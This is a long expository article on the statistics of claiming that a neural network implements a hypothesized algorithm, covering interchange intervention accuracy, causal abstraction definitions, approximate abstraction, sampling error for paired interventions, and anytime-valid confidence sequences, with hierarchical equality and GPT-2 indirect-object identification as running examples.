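# Statistical standards for claiming that a neural network implements a hypothesized algorithm

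## What the claim says and how it is tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network in terms of steps a person can follow. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple numerical units. The units' values for a given input are the network's activations, and the strengths of the connections between units are its weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure the network uses. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly and still not understand how the network gets its answers.

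A claim that a neural network implements an algorithm describes the network at a level between its low-level details and its observable inputs and outputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this the "algorithmic level", a term they borrow from David Marr. A typical claim is that the network first computes one quantity, then another, and then combines them. The evidence usually comes from experiments on a finite sample of inputs, so the claim is partly statistical and needs statistical standards.

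### A running example

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, (x1, x2) and (x3, x4). The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they match in exactly one. For example, the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C).

An obvious way to do this is to check whether the left pair matches, check whether the right pair matches, and compare the two results. The hypothesized algorithm is this procedure written as a small causal model, with a named variable for each intermediate result ("left equality" and "right equality") and a rule for computing it.

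The task comes from research on animals and children. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, describe a view in that literature that success at sameness tasks implies a mental symbolic rule for sameness. They object that newborns and bees are also sensitive to sameness, so the argument would attribute symbols to nearly every creature, and that it would not explain why some of these tasks are much harder than others. In their own experiments, ordinary networks trained only on single pairs solved the hierarchical task with no further training. Therefore, a network's success at the task does not show which method it uses.

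### Same answers, important parts, same steps

Three claims about a network are easy to run together here.

The weakest claim is behavioural, that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm. Running the same inputs through both tests this. But many algorithms give the same answers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the obvious algorithm with one that computes only the left equality and leaves everything else to the final step, and with one that only carries the identity of x1 forward. All three solve the task perfectly, as would a lookup table.

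A claim of importance is that some component of the network matters for the task. The usual test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Much of this work uses a single language task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the small language model GPT-2 small should complete a sentence like "After Anna and Tom got to the office, Tom handed a letter to" with "Anna". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and proposed that the model solves it by finding all the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities).

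Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out the task. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, the units that move information between word positions. To see what it can do alone, they ablated every other head, replacing its output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This keeps what is constant across such sentences and removes information about which name plays which role. Zero was a poor replacement value because later components may rely on a head's average output. The circuit's average lead was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. That figure measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces the full network's behaviour.

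Ablation can mislead whether its effect is small or large. A component may be in use even if ablating it has little effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the "name mover" heads, which copy the chosen name to the output, the average lead fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. A large effect, meanwhile, does not show what the component computes. If ablating some neurons severely reduces performance on hierarchical equality, those neurons might hold the left equality, or they might hold only the identities of x1 and x2 for a later layer to compare.

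The claim that a network implements an algorithm is stronger than both, because it means that the network computes the algorithm's intermediate values and uses them as the algorithm does. The claim concerns what would happen if an intermediate value were different, so testing it requires changing one.

### One interchange by hand

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) laid out the procedure that most later work follows. Researchers write down the hypothesized algorithm, look for places in the network that might hold its variables, and swap the values at those places between runs on two inputs.

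The alignment is the stated correspondence between the algorithm's variables and places in the network. It must specify where each variable is located and how to translate activations there into the variable's values. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a hand-built network for hierarchical equality. Four neurons in its first hidden layer depend on the difference between x1 and x2, and four others depend on the difference between x3 and x4. The alignment assigns the first four to "left equality". Different unequal pairs produce different activations in those neurons, and the alignment translates all of these patterns as "false".

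Now take (A, A, B, C) as the base input, the one being run, and (A, B, D, D) as the source input, the one that supplies a value. In the algorithm, the interchange goes like this:

| Run | Left equality | Right equality | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | true | false | false |
| Source (A, B, D, D) | false | true | false |
| Base, with left equality copied from the source | false | false | true |

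The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the activations of the four left-equality neurons. She then runs the network on the base input, replaces the activations of those four neurons with the recorded values, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the output is "true", the network matches the algorithm on this interchange intervention.

The pair is a good choice because the network answers "false" to both inputs on their own. It would still answer "false" if the swap had no effect, or if the swap transferred the source's whole answer. To pass, the network has to answer something other than "false".

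One success could still be luck. The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b,s) = A(b,s)\,\big]$$

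Here X is the set of inputs, b is the base, and s is the source. N(b, s) is the network's answer after the swap, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

The same paper gives an example of a network that computes logical "and" correctly on every input but still fails this test. One hidden unit computes 0.45x1 + 0.05x2, the other computes 0.05x1 + 0.5x2, and the network outputs "true" when their sum is more than 1. For the four possible inputs the sums are 0, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.05, so only (1, 1) gives "true". The hypothesized algorithm stores x1 in the first unit and x2 in the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping the first unit gives the algorithm a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 to 0.5, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs for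 each unit) fail in this way, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. A single training step aimed at the swaps raised it to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary outputs, which shows that two networks can agree on every input even though only one implements the algorithm.

The gap can be much wider. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines a class of image networks on a task built from handwritten digits. Every network was right on at least 97.6% of held-out images. Some of the networks used the colour of the ink, and these were the most accurate, at 100%. Yet the intended algorithm mispredicted the effects of 52% of the small interventions on them.

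For IOI, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports interchange scores on unmodified GPT-2 from three runs of 200 prompt pairs each. Swapping the outputs of the name mover heads changed the answer as the three-step algorithm predicts 99.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the heads that are supposed to perform the preceding removal step. The 99.5% score is not very informative because the name movers write almost directly to the output. The 64.5% score does bear on the algorithm's actual steps, and it is well below what a faithful 26-head circuit might lead one to expect. It does not necessarily refute the algorithm, because the alignment may have left out other heads that help perform that step.

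### Population, sample and estimate

With three kinds of object, hierarchical equality has 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source for swapping the left equality. These 6,561 interventions are the population, the full set that the claim is about, and a computer can run them all. Swapping both equalities at once, each from its own source, takes 81³ = 531,441 runs, which is still feasible. When the inputs are sentences, or when the network receives its objects as arbitrary lists of numbers, there are too many possible interventions to run, so researchers draw a sample.

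The experimenter wants to estimate the IIA over the whole population, which is fixed but unknown. Suppose she draws 100 of the 6,561 pairs at random and finds agreement on 90, giving an estimate of 0.90. Another 100 pairs would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval accounts for this variation. A textbook calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.96. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, observes that researchers typically report IIA without an interval.

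A null hypothesis is the statement that a test tries to reject. One candidate is that the network and the algorithm agree only half the time, by chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, and for 90 agreements out of 100 it is far below one in a billion. Rejecting this null shows little, because a network that solves the task was already expected to do better than chance. Harder nulls replace chance agreement with the agreement achieved by a randomly chosen circuit or by the same network with its weights scrambled.

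All of these numbers depend on the intervention distribution, the rule for drawing inputs and interventions. If each base input were paired with itself as the source, every swap would leave the network unchanged, and IIA would equal ordinary accuracy. The "and" network would then score 100% instead of 81.25%. The rule matters even when measuring behaviour without interventions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small scores 79.7% on IOI, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. The model is the same, so the difference probably comes from the prompts and the rule for counting an answer as correct, and either percentage is hard to interpret without knowing both.

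### Four ways a claim can fail

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper separates four failures that critics of interpretability tend to group together as "fragility".

**Estimation error** arises when the score comes from 100 pairs rather than 6,561, when it shifts with the random seed, or when the researcher tries many hypotheses without correcting for this. More data and standard corrections help reduce it.

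In **misspecification**, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran into something like this in their 2023 study, when they trained a network on hierarchical equality and looked for the two equalities in its first layer. As long as each variable had to sit in its own group of neurons, the best alignment they found reached an IIA of 0.73. Once they allowed directions, meaning weighted mixtures of neurons, it reached 1.00. A researcher who stopped at groups of neurons would have blamed the algorithm for a fault in the permitted alignments. (Searching through so many possible directions brings risks of its own.)

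**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper's example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. The network still works when Q alone is ablated to zero, which suggests that P is the whole circuit, but ablating P alone gives the same evidence for Q. More data would not resolve the ambiguity, because there are only two possible inputs and both can be tested. Preferring the smaller circuit does not help either, since the two candidates are the same size. An interchange intervention does resolve it. If the network runs on input 0 but P is given the 1 it would hold on input 1, the output is 1, whereas the explanation that only Q matters predicts 0. Interchange interventions are therefore stronger evidence than ablation, although in a large network nobody knows beforehand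 which swaps will distinguish the competing explanations, and a high IIA for one algorithm does not rule out a high IIA for another.

The last failure is an **estimand/claim mismatch**, where the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. The standard example is probing, which trains a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations. A successful probe for left equality shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

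Mismatches of this sort occur in well-known papers. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and judged that five offered a score such as faithfulness or an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. Three more did so in part. None of the ten had a section setting out those assumptions, though six discussed their assumptions elsewhere in the paper. None of the 30 papers in a second audit had such a section either. The evidence is thin in places, since Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, a single coder judged them, and the coders of the 30 worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. The audit shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. *Interpretability in the Wild* is among the five. That is a little harsh, because the paper reported the tests its own circuit failed,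 but its 87% measures how well 26 heads reproduce an average score, not whether those heads compute the three-step algorithm it claims.

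## Exact and approximate abstraction

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how closely a network implements an algorithm, so it requires a definition of exact implementation. That definition comes from the general theory of causal models, which was developed mostly with voters, gases and the climate in mind. Applying it to neural networks requires some adjustments, which affect what a score can mean.

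### The exact definitions

Treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models of the same process. A model's state is the list of values that all its variables take in a run. Two translations connect the models. The state map, written τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The intervention map, written ω, turns a change made inside the network into a change made inside the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i (including the choice of input),

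$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

Here N_i is the state the network reaches under i, and A_ω(i) is the state the algorithm reaches under the translated intervention. The left side runs the network and then translates its state, while the right side translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. For the swap worked by hand earlier, both sides should be "left equality false, right equality false, answer true". IIA checks only the answer, whereas the exact definition requires all the algorithm's variables to match.

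Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the equation is too easy to satisfy if the researcher may choose ω freely. In one of their examples, two models each have two binary variables, X1 and X2. X1 causes X2 in the first model, and the variables are unrelated in the second. Suppose the first model permits only setting X1, and the second permits only setting both variables to the same value. If ω translates "set X1 to 1" as "set both to 1", the equation holds in both directions, so each model counts as an abstraction of the other.

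Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to derive ω from τ. An intervention fixes some of the network's variables and lets the rest vary freely, and τ translates every network state that is still possible into a state of the algorithm. If the translated states are exactly those in which certain algorithm variables have certain values, then ω translates the intervention as setting those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation and cannot be among the permitted interventions. They also require every state of the algorithm to be the translation of some network state. They call the resulting relation a τ-abstraction.

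The choice of permitted interventions still matters, as their example from physics shows. The low-level model contains an object's mass, height and velocity, and the high-level model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, so it corresponds to no intervention on the high-level model. But changing the mass changes the energies. The energy model is therefore an abstraction only if the permitted interventions exclude setting the mass alone.

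Constructive abstraction is the strictest version, and the one Beckers and Halpern expected to be most useful. Every intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the low-level model. The algorithm's variables must also correspond to non-overlapping groups of low-level variables, with each variable's value determined only by its own group. Some low-level variables may be left unassigned. The alignment for the hand-built hierarchical equality network has this form, with some hidden neurons unassigned.

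### Only the values that inputs produce

Taken literally, constructive abstraction requires a translation for every possible combination of values in the four left-equality neurons, including combinations that never occur. Training shapes how a network responds to the activations its inputs produce, but leaves its response to other activations more or less arbitrary, so a network would often fail the literal requirement for reasons unrelated to the task.

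Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore build the translation from inputs. They run the network and the algorithm on the same input and pair the activations in each group with the value of the corresponding variable. Activations that no input produces get no translation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that interventions built from inputs in this way may be more natural for neural networks. If two inputs produce the same activations in a group but different values of the corresponding variable, those activations have no single translation, and the claim fails for that alignment even without an intervention.

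*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this version input-restricted abstraction and describes it as the one practitioners typically use, with directions in the activations allowed as well as groups of neurons. The claim is weaker because it doesn't cover what the network does with any other activations. Its strength also depends on how the alignment is limited, since the paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex alignment can map any algorithm onto any network. The rest of this section assumes an alignment fixed in advance.

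### Why trained networks fall short

Even with three kinds of object, an exact input-restricted abstraction has to survive more than half a million swaps, and one failure refutes it. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that their hand-built network passes, but they chose its weights for the purpose, and even so its exactness depends on the objects. Let p be the distance between the network's representations of x1 and x2, and q the distance between those of x3 and x4. The network separates the two answers by whether

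$$|p-q| - (1-\varepsilon)(p+q)$$

is positive, where ε is a small constant. If only one pair matches, the expression equals ε times the other pair's distance, which is positive. If both match it is zero, and if neither matches it is normally negative. With ε = 0.01, however, it turns positive whenever one distance is less than about 1/200 of the other, so the network takes a near-match for a match. A small enough ε prevents this for three fixed objects. No ε prevents it for objects drawn from a continuous range.

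Trained networks are not built with such care, because ordinary training rewards correct outputs, not tidy intermediate values. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) say in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that high-level models in science are also generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the same point about any abstraction learned from data.

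The answers can still agree almost all the time, because a network's answer is whichever option has the highest logit, and small internal errors rarely change the winner. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) states this as a bound, for a network compared with a simplified version of itself under matching interventions:

$$\Pr(\text{answers differ}) \le \Pr(\text{lead} \le 2\delta) + \Pr(\text{some logit is off by more than } \delta)$$

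Suppose the original network's top logit exceeds its runner-up by more than 0.2 in 97% of swaps, and every logit is within 0.1 of the original network's corresponding logit in 98% of swaps. Then the answers differ in at most 3% + 2% = 5% of swaps, even if no logit matches exactly.

### Worst-case and average error

Beckers and colleagues start from a distance D between two states of the algorithm and measure the largest gap between the two routes:

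$$d(N,A) = \max_{i}\; D\big(\tau(N_i),\, A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

The algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction if this number is at most α, and setting α to zero gives the exact definition. (Their full definition also uses the most favourable matching of background conditions between the models.) They leave D open because it depends on what the researcher cares about. For example, a researcher who doesn't care about one of the variables can give errors in it zero weight.

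One probabilistic version averages the gap over the background conditions in which the system runs and takes the maximum only over interventions. A variant replaces the average gap with the probability that the gap is at least β, which suits a researcher who worries about serious errors but not small ones.

Another version deals with high-level interventions that can be carried out in several ways at the low level. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will not do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. They average over those ways but still take the maximum over high-level interventions. They do this because the purpose of an abstraction is often to leave out rare boundary cases. In hierarchical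 equality, "set left equality to false" can be carried out in as many ways as there are source inputs with an unequal left pair.

A small error in a network's activations can become a large error in the algorithm's variables. Suppose a researcher replaces a network with a simpler one whose activations are always within α of the original's, and then finds an algorithm that abstracts the simpler network exactly. Beckers and colleagues show that the algorithm's error on the original network can be as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation from activations to variables magnifies a difference. This factor can be very large for a true-or-false variable. If an activation shift of 0.01 flips the variable, and a flip counts as a distance of 1, then k is at least 100.

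Geiger and colleagues generalize further. Their measure needs a similarity score for pairs of states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the scores. The statistic could be a minimum, but for IIA it is the mean. Write ℓ(i) for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the answers differ under intervention i and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\ell(i)\big] = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(i)\big]$$

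An IIA of 0.95 is therefore an expected loss of 0.05 under the chosen intervention distribution, with some sampling error if it is estimated from a finite sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) accordingly describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness. But IIA averages over both base and source inputs, whereas the measures used by Beckers and colleagues always include a maximum.

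### Two networks that both score 95%

Suppose an experimenter draws the four objects in hierarchical equality independently and uniformly from 20 kinds, so the right pair matches in one input out of 20 on average. She tests two hypothetical networks by swapping left equality between random pairs of base and source inputs.

The scattered network computes both equalities and compares them, but it gives the wrong answer on 5% of swaps, spread over bases and sources with no pattern. The one-sided network ignores the right pair and answers "true" if the two objects in the left pair differ. Its answer is correct whenever the objects in the right pair differ, which is 95% of the time. Every swap matches the algorithm on those bases and fails on the other 5%. Both networks have an IIA of 0.95, although the one-sided network lacks half the algorithm.

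| Measure of error | Scattered network | One-sided network |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all swaps (1 − IIA) | 5% | 5% |
| Worst single swap | 100% | 100% |
| Worst combination of base input and left-equality value, averaged over sources | about 6% | 100% |

The error on the worst single swap doesn't distinguish the networks, because each answer is either right or wrong and a single failure gives the maximum error. The definition with an intervention distribution does distinguish them. For each base input and value of left equality, it averages the error over all the sources that could supply that value, then takes the worst average. Each average covers at least 8,000 sources, so scattered failures never raise it far above 5%. The one-sided network fails with every source when the base has a matching right pair, so its worst average is 100%.

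This works only if the choice of base input counts as part of the intervention, as it does for Geiger and colleagues. If base inputs count as background conditions, the definition averages over them and the two networks tie again.

In practice, the experimenter can report IIA separately for each kind of base. The scattered network scores about 95% whether or not the right pair matches, while the one-sided network scores 100% on the common kind and 0% on the rare one. She could also draw bases so that half of them have a matching right pair, which would lower the one-sided network's overall score to 50%. Both remedies require her to suspect that the right pair matters. If she doesn't, she has to look for structure in the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also criticizes IIA for not showing how failures are distributed over inputs, and so searches for subsets of inputs on which the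 abstraction is fully faithful.

### Claiming the algorithm for only some inputs

A researcher can claim that a network implements the algorithm on only some inputs, rather than accept a mediocre score on all of them. Early work on causal abstraction in networks, including *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider that test too rigid because a single failed swap disqualifies a set.

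For the one-sided imaginary network, the largest perfect set contains every input whose right pair differs, which is 152,000 of the 160,000 inputs. For the scattered network, a standard formula for random graphs gives a largest perfect set of only about 150 inputs. The one-sided network therefore scores far better on this test, even though it lacks half the algorithm. Restricting a claim can also remove the inputs that would test it. The restricted claim about the one-sided network would still be wrong, because the network never computes right equality. But right equality is "false" for every input in its perfect set, so no swap within the set can reveal the error.

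Pîslar and colleagues propose a more flexible approach that combines several simple algorithms and assigns different inputs to each. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. For each layer, they tested algorithms that store one quantity for later use: a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. They fitted the alignment by searching for suitable directions in the layer's activations.

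Up to layer 4 the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the full sum. In between, the partial sums had intermediate scores. X + Y scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. None of the partial sums was accurate for all inputs at any layer. The network seems to move from one stage to the next gradually, and at different layers for different inputs.

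The algorithm that stores the full sum scored 100% at every layer because it makes no claim about intermediate steps that could be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. They define the strength of a combined hypothesis as the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial algorithms, and its faithfulness as its IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning them all to "X + Y first" gives full strength but lower faithfulness.

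To trace the trade-off, they set a minimum IIA of 1, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8. For each algorithm, they collected inputs, starting with those that took part in the most successful swaps, until adding another would have lowered IIA below the minimum. They assigned the largest set of inputs to its algorithm, then repeated the procedure on the rest. At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the minimum was 0.9 or higher, but not when it was 0.8.

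In a second task, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a minimum IIA of 1, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%. With a minimum of 0.8, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so a researcher using only that threshold could not have told them apart.

These coverage figures make the hypotheses look somewhat better than they are, because the score for a set of inputs counts only swaps in which base and source both belong to it. If 75% of inputs form one set, the tested swaps make up 0.75², or 56%, of all ordered pairs. If the 75% consists of one set with half of the inputs and another with a quarter, the figure is 31%. The procedure also returns only a list of inputs, which cannot be used to predict what the network will do with an input nobody has tried.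 That would take a rule, such as the one Pîslar and colleagues use to illustrate their idea, in which the network adds in a different order depending on the size of X. Their experiments are good evidence that one algorithm per layer is too simple a description of these networks, but weaker evidence that the particular combinations are right.

### Degrees or a tolerance

One reason to treat implementation as a matter of degree is that a network that fails one swap in 6,561 and a network unrelated to the algorithm both simply fail the exact standard. The middle layers of GPT-2 small also suggest that there is often no sharp fact about whether a network implements an algorithm. Finally, the accuracy needed depends on the use. Geiger and colleagues point out that safety might require a perfectly faithful account for some inputs and a much less faithful one for others, so they prefer a family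 of graded measures to a single definition.

The argument for a yes-or-no notion with a tolerance is that people rely on these claims, and someone who uses the algorithm to predict what a network will do after a change needs to know how wrong the prediction can be. A worst-case bound of α provides this for every permitted intervention, while an average does not provide it for any particular one. Pîslar and colleagues similarly worry that a score of 70% could mean either that the explanation is mostly right or that it is completely misleading. Stating a tolerance in advance also makes clear what result would refute the claim. Beckers and colleagues include a tolerance, α, and Geiger and colleagues allow a cut-off on their graded score, but neither group says what the number should be.

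The two positions are close, since a tolerance has to be applied to a graded measure. Choosing which errors to average matters more than choosing between a number and a verdict. With a 10% tolerance on the average loss, both the scattered network and the one-sided network pass. If the same tolerance applies to the worst combination of base input and left-equality value, the scattered network still passes, but the one-sided network fails because it never uses the right-hand pair.

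## Estimating a score from a sample of interventions

Whatever tolerance a researcher sets, she usually has to check it on a sample of interventions. The score she reports is then an estimate of a mean, and Asiaee writes that mean in a form that fits most interventional experiments:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim D\times\Pi}\big[\,Y(X,I)\,\big]$$

X is an input drawn from the input distribution D, I is an intervention drawn from the intervention distribution Π, and Y is a result between 0 and 1. For IIA, Y is 1 if the network and the algorithm agree and 0 if they don't. In a circuit study, Y might be the share of the model's normal behaviour that the circuit restores on one prompt. Until the researcher has stated D and Π, θ has no definite value, and an error bar on an estimate of it is meaningless.

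### Error bars for a fixed number of tests

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that works for any results between 0 and 1. If the experimenter fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where the hat marks the sample average and the logarithm is natural. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and log(2/δ) is about 3.69. Solving for n shows that a half-width of 0.05 takes 738 interventions and a half-width of 0.01 takes 18,445. Five times the precision costs 25 times the work. The larger number is nearly three times the whole population of 6,561 swaps for hierarchical equality with three kinds of object.

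The Hoeffding interval is wide because it has to cover the most variable case, in which half the results are 0 and half are 1. When each result is a success or failure, the exact binomial interval is narrower. It contains every value of θ for which a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. For the 90 agreements out of 100 in the earlier example, Hoeffding gives 0.76 to 1 and the exact method gives 0.82 to 0.95. For the 64.5% interchange score of the name-removal step in IOI, the exact interval is about 0.61 to 0.68 if the 600 prompt pairs were independent, so sampling error does not explain the low score.

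A perfect score needs an error bar too. Suppose the experimenter runs 300 swaps and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of about 7%. The exact limit shrinks roughly as 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 swaps with no failures.

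### Pairs that share inputs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, so 100 inputs give 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible pairings. The formulas above do not apply with n = 9,900, because each input appears in 198 of those pairings and one unusual input affects all 198.

For example, the one-sided network from the last section fails with every source on the roughly 5% of bases whose right pair matches, and never on the rest. If k of the 100 inputs have a matching right pair, exactly k% of the 9,900 swaps fail, so the swaps carry no more information than 100 independent draws. The standard error of the score is about 2.2 percentage points, but a researcher who treated the swaps as independent would report 0.22.

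With fewer inputs she could miss the problem altogether. Twenty inputs give 380 pairings, but there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the twenty has a matching right pair, in which case the one-sided network would get a perfect score. If the 380 pairs were drawn independently, the chance would be about three in a billion.

The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh base and a fresh source for every test. Running all the pairings is also valid and often reduces the error somewhat, but the error bar has to reflect the number of inputs. One safe way to set the error bar for 100 inputs is to consider splitting them into 50 pairs with no input in common. The average over all pairings equals the average over all such splits, so Hoeffding's bound for 50 independent tests also applies to it. That gives a half-width of 0.19 at 95% confidence, which is too wide for the scattered network and roughly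 right for the one-sided one.

### Checking the results along the way

These intervals also assume that the experimenter chose n before she started. She may instead check the score after 100 swaps, run more if it disappoints her, and stop once the interval clears her threshold. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true score at most 5% of the time at any one sample size, but each further look adds another chance of a miss, and stopping only when the interval clears the threshold makes errors in her favour more likely.

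Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates the probability of at least one "significant" result when two treatments are identical and each look at the data uses the 5% level. That probability is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000, and a false alarm is certain with unlimited looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same kind of inflation in false positives in simulated surveys where the experimenter recalculated a conventional p-value after every ten respondents.

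A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n \ge 1\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

This guarantee holds for all n at once, whereas the ordinary one holds only for each n separately. If every interval in the series contains θ, so does the one at which the experimenter stops, whatever her reason for stopping.

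The simplest construction in Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* divides the permitted error δ among the sample sizes. At step n it uses the Hoeffding interval with δ replaced by 6δ/(π²n²), and these amounts add up to δ. After 738 tests the half-width is 0.109, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary fixed-sample interval, and getting it down to 0.05 takes 4,172 tests. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, built a tighter construction that stays within twice the width of the fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size.

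Asiaee's preferred version comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. For each candidate value m of the mean, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that m is wrong. After result B_t his money changes by a factor of 1 + λ_t(B_t − m), so that after n results he has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big)$$

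He chooses the stake λ_t from past results only. If the true mean is m, the bets are fair and his money does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that he ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. For 95% confidence, the experimenter therefore rejects m once the gambler betting against it has 20 dollars. The confidence sequence at any moment consists of the values she has not rejected.

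Suppose the candidate failure rate is m = 0.10, and B is 1 for a failed swap and 0 for a successful one. The gambler thinks failures are rarer than m and stakes λ = −0.5, the largest stake Asiaee allows. Each success multiplies his money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. He reaches 20 dollars after 62 successes in a row, and each failure sets him back by about 12 successes. Asiaee's gambler starts with a stake of zero and raises it as evidence comes in, which adds two tests, so this method needs at least 64 tests to certify a score of 0.90.

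The betting method gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's when the results vary little, because the gambler then wins steadily. The width of Hoeffding's interval depends only on n, so 1,000 identical results and 1,000 coin flips get intervals of the same width. Results vary little when the score is high, which is the case interpretability researchers care about most.

### Hunting for failures without changing the score

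Once a few swaps have failed, a sensible experimenter wants to try more like them. If she then averages everything she has run, the score falls simply because she went looking for trouble. Asiaee's answer is to mix the two kinds of sampling and correct for the mixture. With probability 1 − α she draws the next intervention from the stated distribution Π, and with probability α from any rule q̃ she likes, including one based on the failures so far. She then multiplies the result by the weight

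$$w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{(1-\alpha)\,\Pi(I)+\alpha\,\tilde q(I)}$$

which says how much rarer or commoner that intervention would have been under Π alone. The rule may use all earlier results but not the current one.

In the one-sided network, suppose the experimenter suspects bases with a matching right pair, counts the choice of base as part of the intervention, and sets α = 0.3. Then 33.5% of her tests have such a base instead of 5%. All of these tests fail, so an unweighted average would give a failure rate of 33.5%. Weighting each of them by 0.05/0.335 = 0.149 gives the correct rate of 5% on average. The other tests get the largest possible weight, 1/0.7 = 1.43. This limit matters because a single very large weight could dominate the estimate. Both kinds of confidence sequence still apply after an adjustment for the weights.

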